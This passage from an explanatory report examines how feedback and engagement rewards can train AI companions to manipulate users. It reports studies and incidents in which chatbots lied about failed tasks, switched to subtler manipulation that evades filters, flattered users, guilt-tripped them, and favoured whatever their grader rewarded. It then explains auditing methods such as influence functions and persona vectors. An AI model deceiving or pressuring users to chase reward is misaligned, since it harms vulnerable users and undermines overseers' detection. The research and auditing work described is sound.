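The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which is less blatant and harder to detect. Filtering obvious guilt trips out of a companion's training data might likewise leave gentler ones that still earn the reward.

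Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving positive feedback, the scores were no different from the original model's. The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't much use for detecting the harm either, because in a private scratchpad it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

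The study's main weakness is its simulated feedback. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour in certain situations, and they call the simulation in one setting unrealistic. The experiments show that models can learn to find and exploit such feedback where it exists, but not how many real people would give it. No simulated user said goodbye to a companion, so applying the results to guilt-tripping requires assuming that some users would reward it, perhaps because "I need you" makes a lonely person feel wanted.

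Conversations in the study lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the model did not become noticeably more harmful. It is still unknown whether a companion trained on a reward could learn a strategy that takes weeks to work.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest public case of a user-feedback reward going wrong involves ChatGPT, a general assistant. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

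OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

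Testing one layer at a time can fail in that situation. OpenAI published no results from versions that lacked only the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused. Researchers also disagree about how much preference training adds to the sycophancy that models have already learned. Still, OpenAI could see its own training records and had little to gain by blaming a signal it had chosen to add.

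Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, but its automated evaluations looked good and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' ratings over the testers' reports and later called this "the wrong call".

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, adds a detail that matters more for companions. Four OpenAI employees said users were more likely to return daily to this version, known inside the company as HH. However, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's account discusses flattery and emotional harm but not this tendency to prolong conversations. If the employees are right, the same update increased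 both the flattery and this tendency, though nobody has shown that the thumbs reward caused both.

### Romance and longer conversations

A company that rewards long conversations may also reward whatever tends to occur in them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, not a companion app, but all 19 people formed strong bonds with the chatbot. Another language model labelled the messages for 28 features, such as romantic interest and claims that the chatbot was conscious.

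The researchers used regression to predict how much longer a conversation would last after each message, accounting for the message's position in it. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also continued longer after the chatbot claimed to be conscious.

This is only a correlation, and people who are already absorbed in a chat may be more likely to bring up love. Users often did so themselves, and after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. The sample is also small and unrepresentative, since everyone in it had come forward because of harm.

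A reward model trained to predict whether people keep talking learns from whatever patterns are in the logs. If romantic replies tend to precede more messages, the model may score them highly even where romance wasn't the reason people stayed. A companion trained on those scores could become more romantic than its users want. Nie and colleagues found a similar fault in their own reward models, which gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the quality of the latest reply.

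### Does the model follow its grader?

A reward can shape a model in two ways. It can build a simple habit, so that the companion pleads when users say goodbye because pleading scored well in training. Or it can train the model to work out which outputs the automated grader scores highly and produce those. A companion of the second kind might behave differently whenever it picked up signs that the scoring had changed.

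In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for the second possibility. They changed what the model believed by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may realise that it is being tested.

They made two copies of the same model. The documents for the first copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The documents for the second reversed these preferences. Setting the two authorities against each other matters because, in early trials, models that learned one authority's preference assumed that the others shared it. The measure is the difference between the copies:

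gap = rate when the grader favours the behaviour − rate when the leaders favour it

The team applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty to its supervisor or break it to finish some work. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The model had apparently become much more responsive to its grader as training went on.

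The researchers also checked the method on three models, each trained to please the grader, users or company leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

So far, Højmark and colleagues have tested only coding and honesty tasks, and they limit their claims to those. To adapt the method to a companion, an auditor would write two sets of documents and train a copy of the model on each. In the first set, graders would reward keeping users in the chat while the company wanted them free to leave. The second set would reverse these preferences. The auditor would then send both copies the same goodbye messages. If the first copy guilt-tripped users far more often, the behaviour would depend partly on what the model has learned about how it is scored.

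A gap near zero would not rule out the reward as the cause, because a habit built by reward can persist even if the model has no concept of a grader. This may be the more likely case for companions, since o3's training tasks had clear signs of how they would be graded, while a chat about someone's day gives few clues about what earns a good score.

### How to audit a reward

An auditor with access to the reward model can begin by using it to score matched replies. The auditor collects conversations that end in a goodbye and writes several replies to each, keeping length and warmth as similar as possible. For example, a user with a job interview in the morning might say that they need some sleep.

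| Reply | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Good night! I hope tomorrow goes well." | Plain | 0.4 |
| "Already? I'll just sit here on my own, then." | Guilt trip | 1.5 |
| "Good night! What time is the interview, by the way?" | Innocent question | 1.7 |

Many reward models, including Meta's, learn from pairs of replies so that the difference between two scores, d, gives the probability that the higher-scoring reply is preferred, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The guilt trip scores 1.1 higher than the plain reply, which corresponds to being preferred in about 75% of comparisons. But the innocent question scores higher still, so this reward model seems to favour any reply that invites an answer, and the guilt trip benefits from that. Without the innocent question, the auditor might have concluded that the model favoured guilt specifically.

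A single conversation is weak evidence. If the reward model scores guilt trips above plain replies in 150 of 200 different conversations, the rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The auditor should repeat the comparison with different kinds of relationship and user, since a reward model could score guilt trips higher in romantic conversations while showing no preference in conversations between friends.

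Reinforcement learning can make a behaviour more common even when the reward model doesn't favour it. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that their reward model saw, so it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the training conversations, whose style the model copied and amplified. Guilt-tripping could spread in the same way if the training conversations already contain a lot of it.

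If an app selects among candidate replies, the auditor's next test is to switch selection off and send the same goodbyes. If the app keeps its rejected candidates, the auditor may not need to rerun anything. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 goodbyes with four candidates each, and 200 of the 4,000 candidates (5%) are guilt trips. If 170 of the 1,000 replies that users received (17%) are guilt trips, selection has raised the rate of guilt trips by 12 percentage points.

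However, the logs show only how selection affects each reply, and a needy line in one reply makes needy lines in later replies more likely. To measure this cumulative effect, the auditor would run whole conversations with selection on and off.

If the reward has changed the weights, the strongest test is to train versions of the model with different amounts of that reward, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. A less demanding option is a method Meta already uses to catch quirks of style. Nie and colleagues compare how often a feature, such as the phrase "I feel like", appears in the preferred and rejected replies in the training data. They also check the model's output after each stage of training to see where the feature becomes more common. An auditor could track guilt trips in the same way. Meta's main published measures include emojis, preachiness and unnecessary refusals, but not pressure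 on users to stay.

A/B test records can show how a change affected real users. If a company has kept the conversations from both groups, an auditor can count guilt trips in each. Because the test assigns users to versions at random, a large difference in the counts must come from what changed between the versions. An update may change several things at once, as the GPT-4o update did, so the auditor also needs a list of the changes.

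The records should also include which measurement decided the launch and how long the company spent collecting it. Chai normally measured conversation length over about twelve hours, and Meta ran its tests for a week. Neither is long enough to find out whether users come to resent a companion that makes leaving difficult. The records should include any doubts that staff raised as well. Khaleej Times reports that the OpenAI team that checked the model's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

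## Estimating the influence of individual training examples

Once an auditor has traced guilt-tripping to a training stage, they can try to identify which examples in that stage caused it. If a few hundred sulky dialogues are responsible, a company could remove them and keep the rest of the data. Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour, and its best-known tool is the influence function.

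### Removing one example and retraining

The ideal test of a training example's influence is leave-one-out retraining. Researchers remove the example from the training data, retrain the model from the start and measure how its behaviour changes.

Measuring an example's influence by retraining the model without it takes a complete training run for each example. The training data of OLMo-2-32B contains 3.2 billion documents, so testing them all would take 3.2 billion runs.

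Unlimited computing power wouldn't fully solve the problem. Training involves chance, such as the order in which the model reads the examples, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. The effect of one dialogue can easily be smaller than that difference. Sindlinger and colleagues cite studies that criticise leave-one-out retraining for this reason, and others that criticise it for missing the effects of groups. The second criticism is the overdetermination problem again, since removing one of ten thousand passages that show lovers pleading would change almost nothing.

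### How an influence function works

An influence function uses the finished model to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining. It calculates the effect of giving one example very slightly less weight in training, then extrapolates to removing it.

The calculation uses the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text it is supposed to predict. It has three ingredients:

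- **The query gradient.** The query is the output to be explained, such as a guilt-tripping reply. Its gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss on that reply would change if the weight increased slightly.
- **The training-example gradient.** This is the same list for one training example. It shows how the example pulls on each weight.
- **The inverse Hessian.** The Hessian is a table that describes how the pull of the whole training set changes as the weights move. Where that pull grows quickly, the other examples hold the weights firmly in place, and removing one example barely shifts them. Multiplying by the inverse of the table makes this adjustment.

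In symbols, θ stands for the trained weights, n for the number of examples, z for the example in question and q for the query. Training has found the θ that minimises the average loss, so the pulls of all the examples cancel out. Now give z a little extra importance, ε. The weights have to move until the pulls balance again:

average gradient + ε × (gradient of z) = 0

Working out how θ must change to maintain this balance gives

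dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z)

where H is the Hessian and g(z) is the gradient of z. Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the weights shift by about H⁻¹g(z)/n. Multiplying that shift by the query gradient gives the change in the loss on the query:

influence of z on q ≈ g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z) / n

A positive score means that the model would be less likely to give the guilt-tripping reply without z, and a negative score means that it would be more likely to.

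### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose a model is one number, θ, fitted to the data points 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a point z is (θ − z)². The best fit is the average, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the best fit to 2.

The influence function estimates this using only the original fit. The gradient for the 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The Hessian is the average second derivative of the loss, which is 2. The estimated shift is therefore (−12 ÷ 2) ÷ 4 = −1.5, which gives a new fit of 2.5, compared with the true answer of 2.

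The estimated shift is in the right direction but a quarter too small, because the formula still uses the curvature from all four points although only three remain. In this simple model, the estimated shift is always (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so the error would be negligible with a million points.

Adding a query exposes another kind of error. If the query is the number 1, its gradient at the original fit is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, and the predicted change in its loss is 6 × −1.5 = −9. The loss actually falls from 9 to 1, a change of −8, so the estimate is good. If the query is 3, the formula predicts a change of −3, but the loss is 1 both before and after. The loss falls as the fit approaches 3 and rises again after the fit passes it, and a straight-line estimate doesn't account for that rise.

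### Where large models break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop training large models well before that. The derivation also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, because otherwise the Hessian may have no usable inverse. In a neural network, many combinations of weights can change without affecting the loss, and the loss curves downwards in some directions.

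Researchers usually make the Hessian invertible by adding a small constant to it, which is called damping. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Bae and others showing that after such fixes, the score no longer estimates the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian is also too large for any computer to store, let alone invert. It has a row and a column for every weight, which makes 49 quintillion entries.

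### Cheaper versions of the formula

The practical methods differ mainly in how they replace or omit the Hessian. Gradient similarity omits it and scores each training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the query's, which takes one gradient per example and no other preparation.

TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients themselves. It scales down directions in which many gradients are large, so that features common to most text don't dominate the scores. This takes one extra pass through the training data.

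K-FAC treats each layer of the model separately and summarises its curvature in two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full curvature table would have 256 trillion entries, compared with 32 million in total for the two small tables. The method assumes that the inputs and output gradients are statistically independent, which is only roughly true. EK-FAC partly corrects for this with another pass through the data. In a comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, the correction raised the average share of relevant examples among the top ten only from 55.9% to 56.1%.

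A single gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so researchers often compress gradients by randomly mixing their entries into a much shorter list. This roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.

### Methods that follow the training run

Another family of methods drops the assumption that training has finished. They start from the small push that an example gave the weights when the model read it, then calculate how each later training step passed that push on. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse a standard version:

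influence ≈ η · g(q) · [product over later steps of (I − ηₜHₜ)] · g(z)

η is the learning rate (the size of the training step) when the model trained on z. Each later step t multiplies the push by a factor that depends on that step's learning rate, ηₜ, and curvature, Hₜ. I is the identity matrix, which by itself would leave the push unchanged.

This formula assumes training with plain gradient descent, but nearly all modern language models use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and carries momentum from earlier steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW that raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for one GPT-2 model.

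SOURCE and MAGIC also follow the training run. SOURCE divides it into segments and works from a few checkpoints in each. MAGIC replays the whole run and calculates how the final loss depends on each training example, which is more exact but needs far more memory.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods with actual retraining in *dattri-LLM*. They trained three models for 16 steps on 512 short passages from Wikipedia. They then replayed the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages (the queries). The table shows how well each method's ranking of the 50 passages matched the measured effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none) and how long it took to score all 64 queries on one high-end graphics chip.

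| Method | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 seconds) | 0.33 (5 minutes) | 0.37 (6 minutes) |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 seconds) | 0.43 (7 minutes) | 0.40 (57 minutes) |
| SOURCE | 0.77 (14 minutes) | 0.28 (7.8 hours) | Exceeded disk space |
| MAGIC | 0.83 (21 minutes) | Exceeded memory | Exceeded memory |
| AdamW version, using a sample of weights | 0.76 (28 seconds) | 0.64 (under 2 minutes) | 0.63 (under 3 minutes) |

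The AdamW version looks best for larger models, though three of the five researchers behind this comparison also helped to develop it. The comparison also used only sixteen training steps. Deng and colleagues found that these estimates get worse as the learning rate rises and as more steps follow the example. For the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, the correlation fell from 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried to 0.28 at the highest. Because pretraining takes many thousands of steps, the estimates would probably be less accurate there than the table suggests.

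### What it costs on a large model

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tested the speed of gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights, using 512 passages. They did not check in this test whether the scores were right. On four high-end chips, EK-FAC processed 5.6 passages per second for this model and 16.1 for one with 32 billion weights, where each passage was 512 tokens long.

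At the second rate, scoring the 4.6 trillion tokens behind OLMo-2-32B would take about 18 years. With 4,000 chips it would take about a week. A large AI company could afford that, but an outside auditor could not, so researchers usually score only a sample of the data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and others, who did this with EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion weights.

Fine-tuning data is much more manageable. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) measured how long it takes to score 10,000 chats for a model with a billion weights. LESS, an established gradient method, took 80 minutes. The paper's own method, which trains a small model to imitate gradient-based rankings, took two minutes after about four minutes of preparation. The small model's accuracy drops sharply on text unlike its training examples, so an auditor would have to train it on companion chats.

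### A test with a known answer

Comparing a method's predictions with the results of retraining shows whether it can predict small changes in loss, but not whether the passages it ranks highest contain what an investigator is looking for. Sindlinger and colleagues designed their evaluation to test the latter, using models small enough to retrain.

They started from the filtering experiments described earlier, which compared a model trained on all the text with one trained without the sentences that had a given property. If only the first model got a test item right, it had presumably learned the answer from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions, applied to the first model, ranked those sentences highly.

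The researchers used GPT-2 small for training sets of 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens and the larger GPT-2 medium for sets of up to 5.6 billion. They tested the models on four grammatical patterns and on facts such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. For each test, they ranked about 5 million sentences using gradient similarity, TrackStar, K-FAC and BM25, a standard form of keyword search that gives more weight to rare words.

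Each grammar query was a pair of sentences that differed only in the grammatical property being tested, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence's score was its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. Influence on what the two versions share, such as boys and injuries, should then largely cancel out.

The table shows the highest share of the top ten sentences that actually had the property, for models trained on the largest sets.

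| Property | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative | Up to 51% | Worse |
| "Himself" or "herself" matching its subject | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on a mixed corpus | 35% | Worse |
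| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC was the best influence method on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was the best on facts, and gradient similarity was generally the weakest.

Many of the sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it teaches the model that "boy" goes with "his". For facts, the indirect evidence was weaker. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These scored too high because the researchers adjust all gradients to the same length before comparing them, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

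Pairing the sentences was essential for two of the grammatical patterns, "anymore" and "himself". For these, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone did not reliably find the relevant examples. For the other two patterns and for facts, the paired and unpaired rankings were fairly similar.

This is the most direct evidence that influence functions can find the source of something a model learned. The tests also favoured the method, because the researchers chose properties that specific sentences were likely to teach and tested only items whose source they had confirmed. Only 261 facts qualified for the Wikipedia model. Guilt-tripping is less well defined than any of these patterns, and its sources are probably more scattered.

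### When keyword search does better

Earlier studies, which Sindlinger and colleagues summarise, found influence functions less effective for tracing facts. Akyürek and others fine-tuned a model on facts it had not known and found that BM25 was better than a gradient method at identifying the examples containing those facts. Chang and others found that BM25 also outperformed TrackStar, the method they had developed, at retrieving passages that state a fact. Ruis and others found that documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

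In the controlled evaluation, keyword search (BM25) did worse on facts, but the paired queries put it at a disadvantage. When two queries differ only in "France" and "Germany", subtracting one keyword score from the other cancels the shared words and leaves a search for "France". BM25 improved substantially when the query was the correct sentence alone.

Kachler and colleagues found a clearer advantage for gradients. In a collection of 5,473 examples, LESS ranked 50% of the examples stating a given fact in its top 50, compared with 35% for BM25. Gradients also did much better at finding 66 toxic chats hidden among 10,000 ordinary ones. Finding toxic chats is closer to finding guilt trips, which may contain no telltale words.

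Most of these tests measure how well a method finds text that states a fact, as a search engine does, but the model may have learned the fact from other text. In the grammar experiments by Dai and colleagues, removing influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Keyword search can therefore outperform other methods at retrieval and still miss some of the text the model learned from. It is a useful baseline because it needs little compute, and a method that needs much more adds little if it returns much the same passages.

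### Deleting, repeating or rewriting the examples

If a high score identifies a cause, deleting the highest-scoring examples should weaken the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The behaviour they studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Abstention, like guilt-tripping, appears across many topics, so their method is a useful template for studying companions.

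Their query was a set of 300 unanswerable questions, such as how long it would be before AI takes over the world, each paired with a reply that declined to answer. They used EK-FAC to score every fine-tuning example by its influence on the average probability of those replies. One supposedly helpful example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland and was paired with a refusal. A supposedly harmful one asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know" and was paired with a confident answer.

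The researchers took 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from either end of the ranking and deleted the examples, counted them twice, or rewrote only the answers. They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, and compared the results with those from making the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

Deletion and double counting had weak effects that didn't reliably exceed those of the random changes and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Other weightings didn't help. Rewriting the answers worked far better. Replacing them with refusals made the models abstain more, replacing them with attempts to answer made the models abstain less, and both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples. Refusals of unsafe requests showed a similar contrast.

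This is a problem for attribution, because influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deleting or double counting examples. The ranking did find examples where a new answer would have an unusually large effect, but that only shows how to change a behaviour, not where it came from. A company could fix its companion by using such a ranking to replace sulky goodbyes with warm ones, without having shown that the original goodbyes caused the problem.

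Luo and colleagues give no single explanation for the failure. The model may have learned the same behaviour from the remaining 97.5% of the data, in which case deleting any small group of examples would have little effect.

### Different methods, different culprits

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve attribution methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The methods fall into four families, which compare examples by their gradients, the model's internal activity, the output of a separate text-comparison model, or shared words. They fine-tuned every model on each of five datasets and used each method to rank 1,000 documents from that dataset.

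Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, whichever model the researchers used. Even within a family, agreement was usually only moderate. For instance, rankings from plain gradient similarity were almost uncorrelated with those from a Hessian-based method.

The details of the calculation can also change the rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of running K-FAC or EK-FAC on large datasets. Two gave nearly identical rankings, but their correlation with the third was between 0.20 and 0.75, depending on the type of query. They used only 16 queries for each pattern, so those figures are rough.

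Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement rather than accuracy, so their results don't show which method is right. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A companion company might prefer a method that points to old novels over one that points to dialogues it commissioned. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the method and the query before seeing any rankings and reporting the results of every method they try, especially if the result may end up in court.

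### Tracing a guilt-tripping reply

Suppose a user tells an AI companion that they need some sleep, and it answers, "Already? I'll just sit here on my own, then." An auditor has the model and its data, and wants to know which fine-tuning examples contributed to that reply.

A good query compares the reply with one that is as similar as possible but without the guilt, such as "Already? I'll just sit here and read, then." The auditor scores each training example by its influence on the original reply minus its influence on the guilt-free one. Using the original reply alone would be a mistake because its loss also depends on its casual tone and the subject of bedtime, so the top of the list might be full of harmless chats about being tired.

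One pair is too few, because "on my own" could match any text about living alone. As Luo and colleagues did for abstention, the auditor would collect a few hundred pairs covering different relationships, reasons for leaving and kinds of guilt, then average the scores. The auditor could instead base the query on a trait measured in the model's internal activity.

The ranked list might look like this, with invented passages and scores.

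| Rank | Training example | Score | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commissioned dialogue: "Fine, go. I'll be here by myself, as usual." | 0.31 | A direct example |
| 2 | Role-play log in which a husband sulks while his wife packs for a trip | 0.24 | The same behaviour in other words |
| 3 | "Alone again." | 0.20 | Possibly just the effect of a short text |
| 4 | Advice on leaving a partner who makes you feel guilty | 0.17 | Indirect evidence, though it condemns the behaviour |
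| 5 | Chat about a quiet evening at home | 0.15 | Probably irrelevant |
| Last | Commissioned dialogue: "Sleep well! Tell me about it tomorrow." | −0.27 | Works against guilt-tripping |

The sources of the top few hundred examples are more informative than the differences between neighbouring ranks, which mean little. If commissioned dialogues make up 5% of the fine-tuning data but 60% of the top 300 examples, they deserve a closer look. The auditor should also have people label those 300 examples alongside 300 random ones without knowing which are which, because someone who expects to find guilt will notice it in almost any scene between lovers.

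Even a striking list of the training examples with the highest estimated influence is only a hypothesis about what caused the behaviour. To test it, the auditor would repeat the fine-tuning several times without the commissioned dialogues that contain guilt-tripping, and several times without an equal number of commissioned dialogues that don't contain it. If the companion's rate of guilt-tripping fell from 40% to 15% without the guilt-tripping dialogues, but only to 38% without the others, the guilt-tripping dialogues would be a cause.

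### Why reinforcement learning is different

All these methods assume a fixed set of training examples. Supervised fine-tuning has one, and so does DPO when the company collects the pairs of replies in advance. But in reinforcement learning, the model generates its training data during training.

Suppose a companion happens to write a guilt trip in the third round of training, and that reply gets a high score. The update makes guilt trips slightly more likely, so the fourth round contains more of them, and those also score well. Without the first guilt trip, the later ones might not have appeared. The usual formula can't account for this effect because it holds the rest of the data constant.

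*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence one training round at a time. Within a round the model learns from a fixed batch, so ordinary gradient comparisons apply. This method can show which replies pushed the model towards guilt-tripping in, say, round 50, but not how the behaviour began.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) extend the calculation across rounds. They define a sample's effect as the change that would result from removing it once and replaying all later training, including the new samples that the altered model would produce. Their estimator tracks the sample's effect on both later updates and later samples. In a simulated moon-landing game, some samples that looked harmful within a single round helped in the long run.

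In tests on two simulated robots, the correlations between the estimates and the results of actual retraining were only 0.19 and 0.22, though a simpler gradient method reached just 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out the effect on later samples made almost no difference, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, which gives a habit little time to reinforce itself.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment for chatbots, which planted a behaviour in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Nautiyal first gave the model a few examples in which it answered the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some early replies containing "QZXBT", so Nautiyal knew which replies were responsible for the behaviour. In a similar earlier setup, retraining without the rewarded replies had reduced the behaviour by 15 to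 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other replies had no effect.

The attribution methods mostly identified the steps at which the model learned a lot, not the replies that taught it "QZXBT". The training samples they ranked highest included the rewarded replies at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, did about as well, and it matched or beat the best method in two of the three training runs. When Nautiyal scored individual replies, the results varied between training runs and even between fresh sets of replies from the same model.

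In all three runs, the gradient for the planted word matched the query when Nautiyal built the query from places where the word occurred in the model's real replies, but the match was close to zero or negative when he put the word at the start of an invented reply. For a companion, this suggests building the query with guilt trips from real chats and inventing only the guilt-free alternatives.

An auditor can sometimes avoid the difficulty by examining the reward model, which usually learns from a fixed set of examples, such as Chai's 50 million partial conversations, so ordinary influence functions apply. The auditor would rank these examples by their influence on the gap between the model's scores for a guilt trip and for a plain goodbye. If the most influential examples were chats in which users had written back to protest, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that annoyed replies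 were counted as signs of interest.

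## Searching training data with the model's internal representations

An influence query built on the exact words of a jealous reply also retrieves text about the reply's topic. Averaging over several hundred contrast pairs reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Another approach is to find the direction in the model's internal activity that tracks jealousy and use it to search the training data.

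Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Concept Influence* by asking a model fine-tuned on extreme political opinions how to take revenge on someone. Its violent answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. According to an ordinary influence function, the training topics behind the answer included legal terms, tax relief and "culinary experiences". When the researchers instead measured influence on a direction for evil, the top topics included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. They chose this single reply as an illustration, so their retraining experiments are better evidence.

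### Computing a direction

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, its activity at each token is a list of several thousand numbers. The usual recipe for finding a trait in those numbers comes from Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and others published in 2025. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Researchers write twenty questions and five versions of an instruction to show the trait, each with a counterpart that asks for the opposite.
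2. The model answers every question under every instruction, which gives 100 replies meant to show the trait and 100 meant not to.
3. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard replies that fail on either.
4. They average the activity at one layer over all the tokens of each reply, then over all the replies on each side.
5. They subtract one average from the other.

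direction v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

Suppose the activity were only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for jealous replies and (1, 2) for relaxed ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction, (4, 0). The second number cancels out because it is the same for both sets; it might track the fact that all the replies are about dinner. To score a new text, researchers project its activity onto the direction, which means they measure how far the activity extends along that direction. A text with activity (4, 7) scores 4, because the second number doesn't affect the score.

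The subtraction removes only what the two sets of replies share. If the jealous replies are also longer or sadder than the relaxed ones, the direction will partly track length or sadness.

### Checking it by steering

A direction can separate two sets of replies without having any effect on what the model writes. Steering tests this. While the model answers new, neutral prompts, researchers change its activity at the chosen layer:

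new activity = old activity + c × (typical size of the activity) × v / |v|

The number c sets the strength. If jealous replies become more common as c rises and rarer when c is negative, and the text stays coherent, the direction affects jealousy. A random direction of the same size serves as a control.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to a steering study of companions. The researchers trained a direction for "relationship-seeking" behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B instead of computing it by subtraction. In a check with 297 people, stronger steering steadily increased the behaviour with no significant loss of coherence. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. When conversations ended, people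 given relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale than people given relationship-avoiding versions.

This direction therefore affected people as well as text. It would still be a poor tool for finding guilt trips, because it combines humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience, so a training dialogue could score highly just for being funny. Kirk and colleagues did not use it to search training data.

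### Screening examples before fine-tuning

Chen and others used persona vectors to predict how a set of examples would change a model before anyone trained on it. The method needs the direction, the examples and the model as it stands before fine-tuning. For each example, the model writes its own reply to the same message, and the researchers compare the two replies:

score = v · (activity on the training reply − activity on the model's own reply)

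Suppose a commissioned goodbye, "Fine, go. I'll be here by myself, as usual", projects to 3.0 on a guilt direction. If the model would have written a plain good night that projects to 0.5, the score is 2.5, and training on the example should push the model towards guilt. If the model already writes lines that project to 3.0, the score is zero because the example is no more guilt-inducing than the model's own output. The average score over the dataset predicts how far fine-tuning will shift the trait.

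A version that needs less compute, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter, leaves out the model's own reply and uses only the projection of the training reply. It would give the goodbye a score of 3.0 in both cases.

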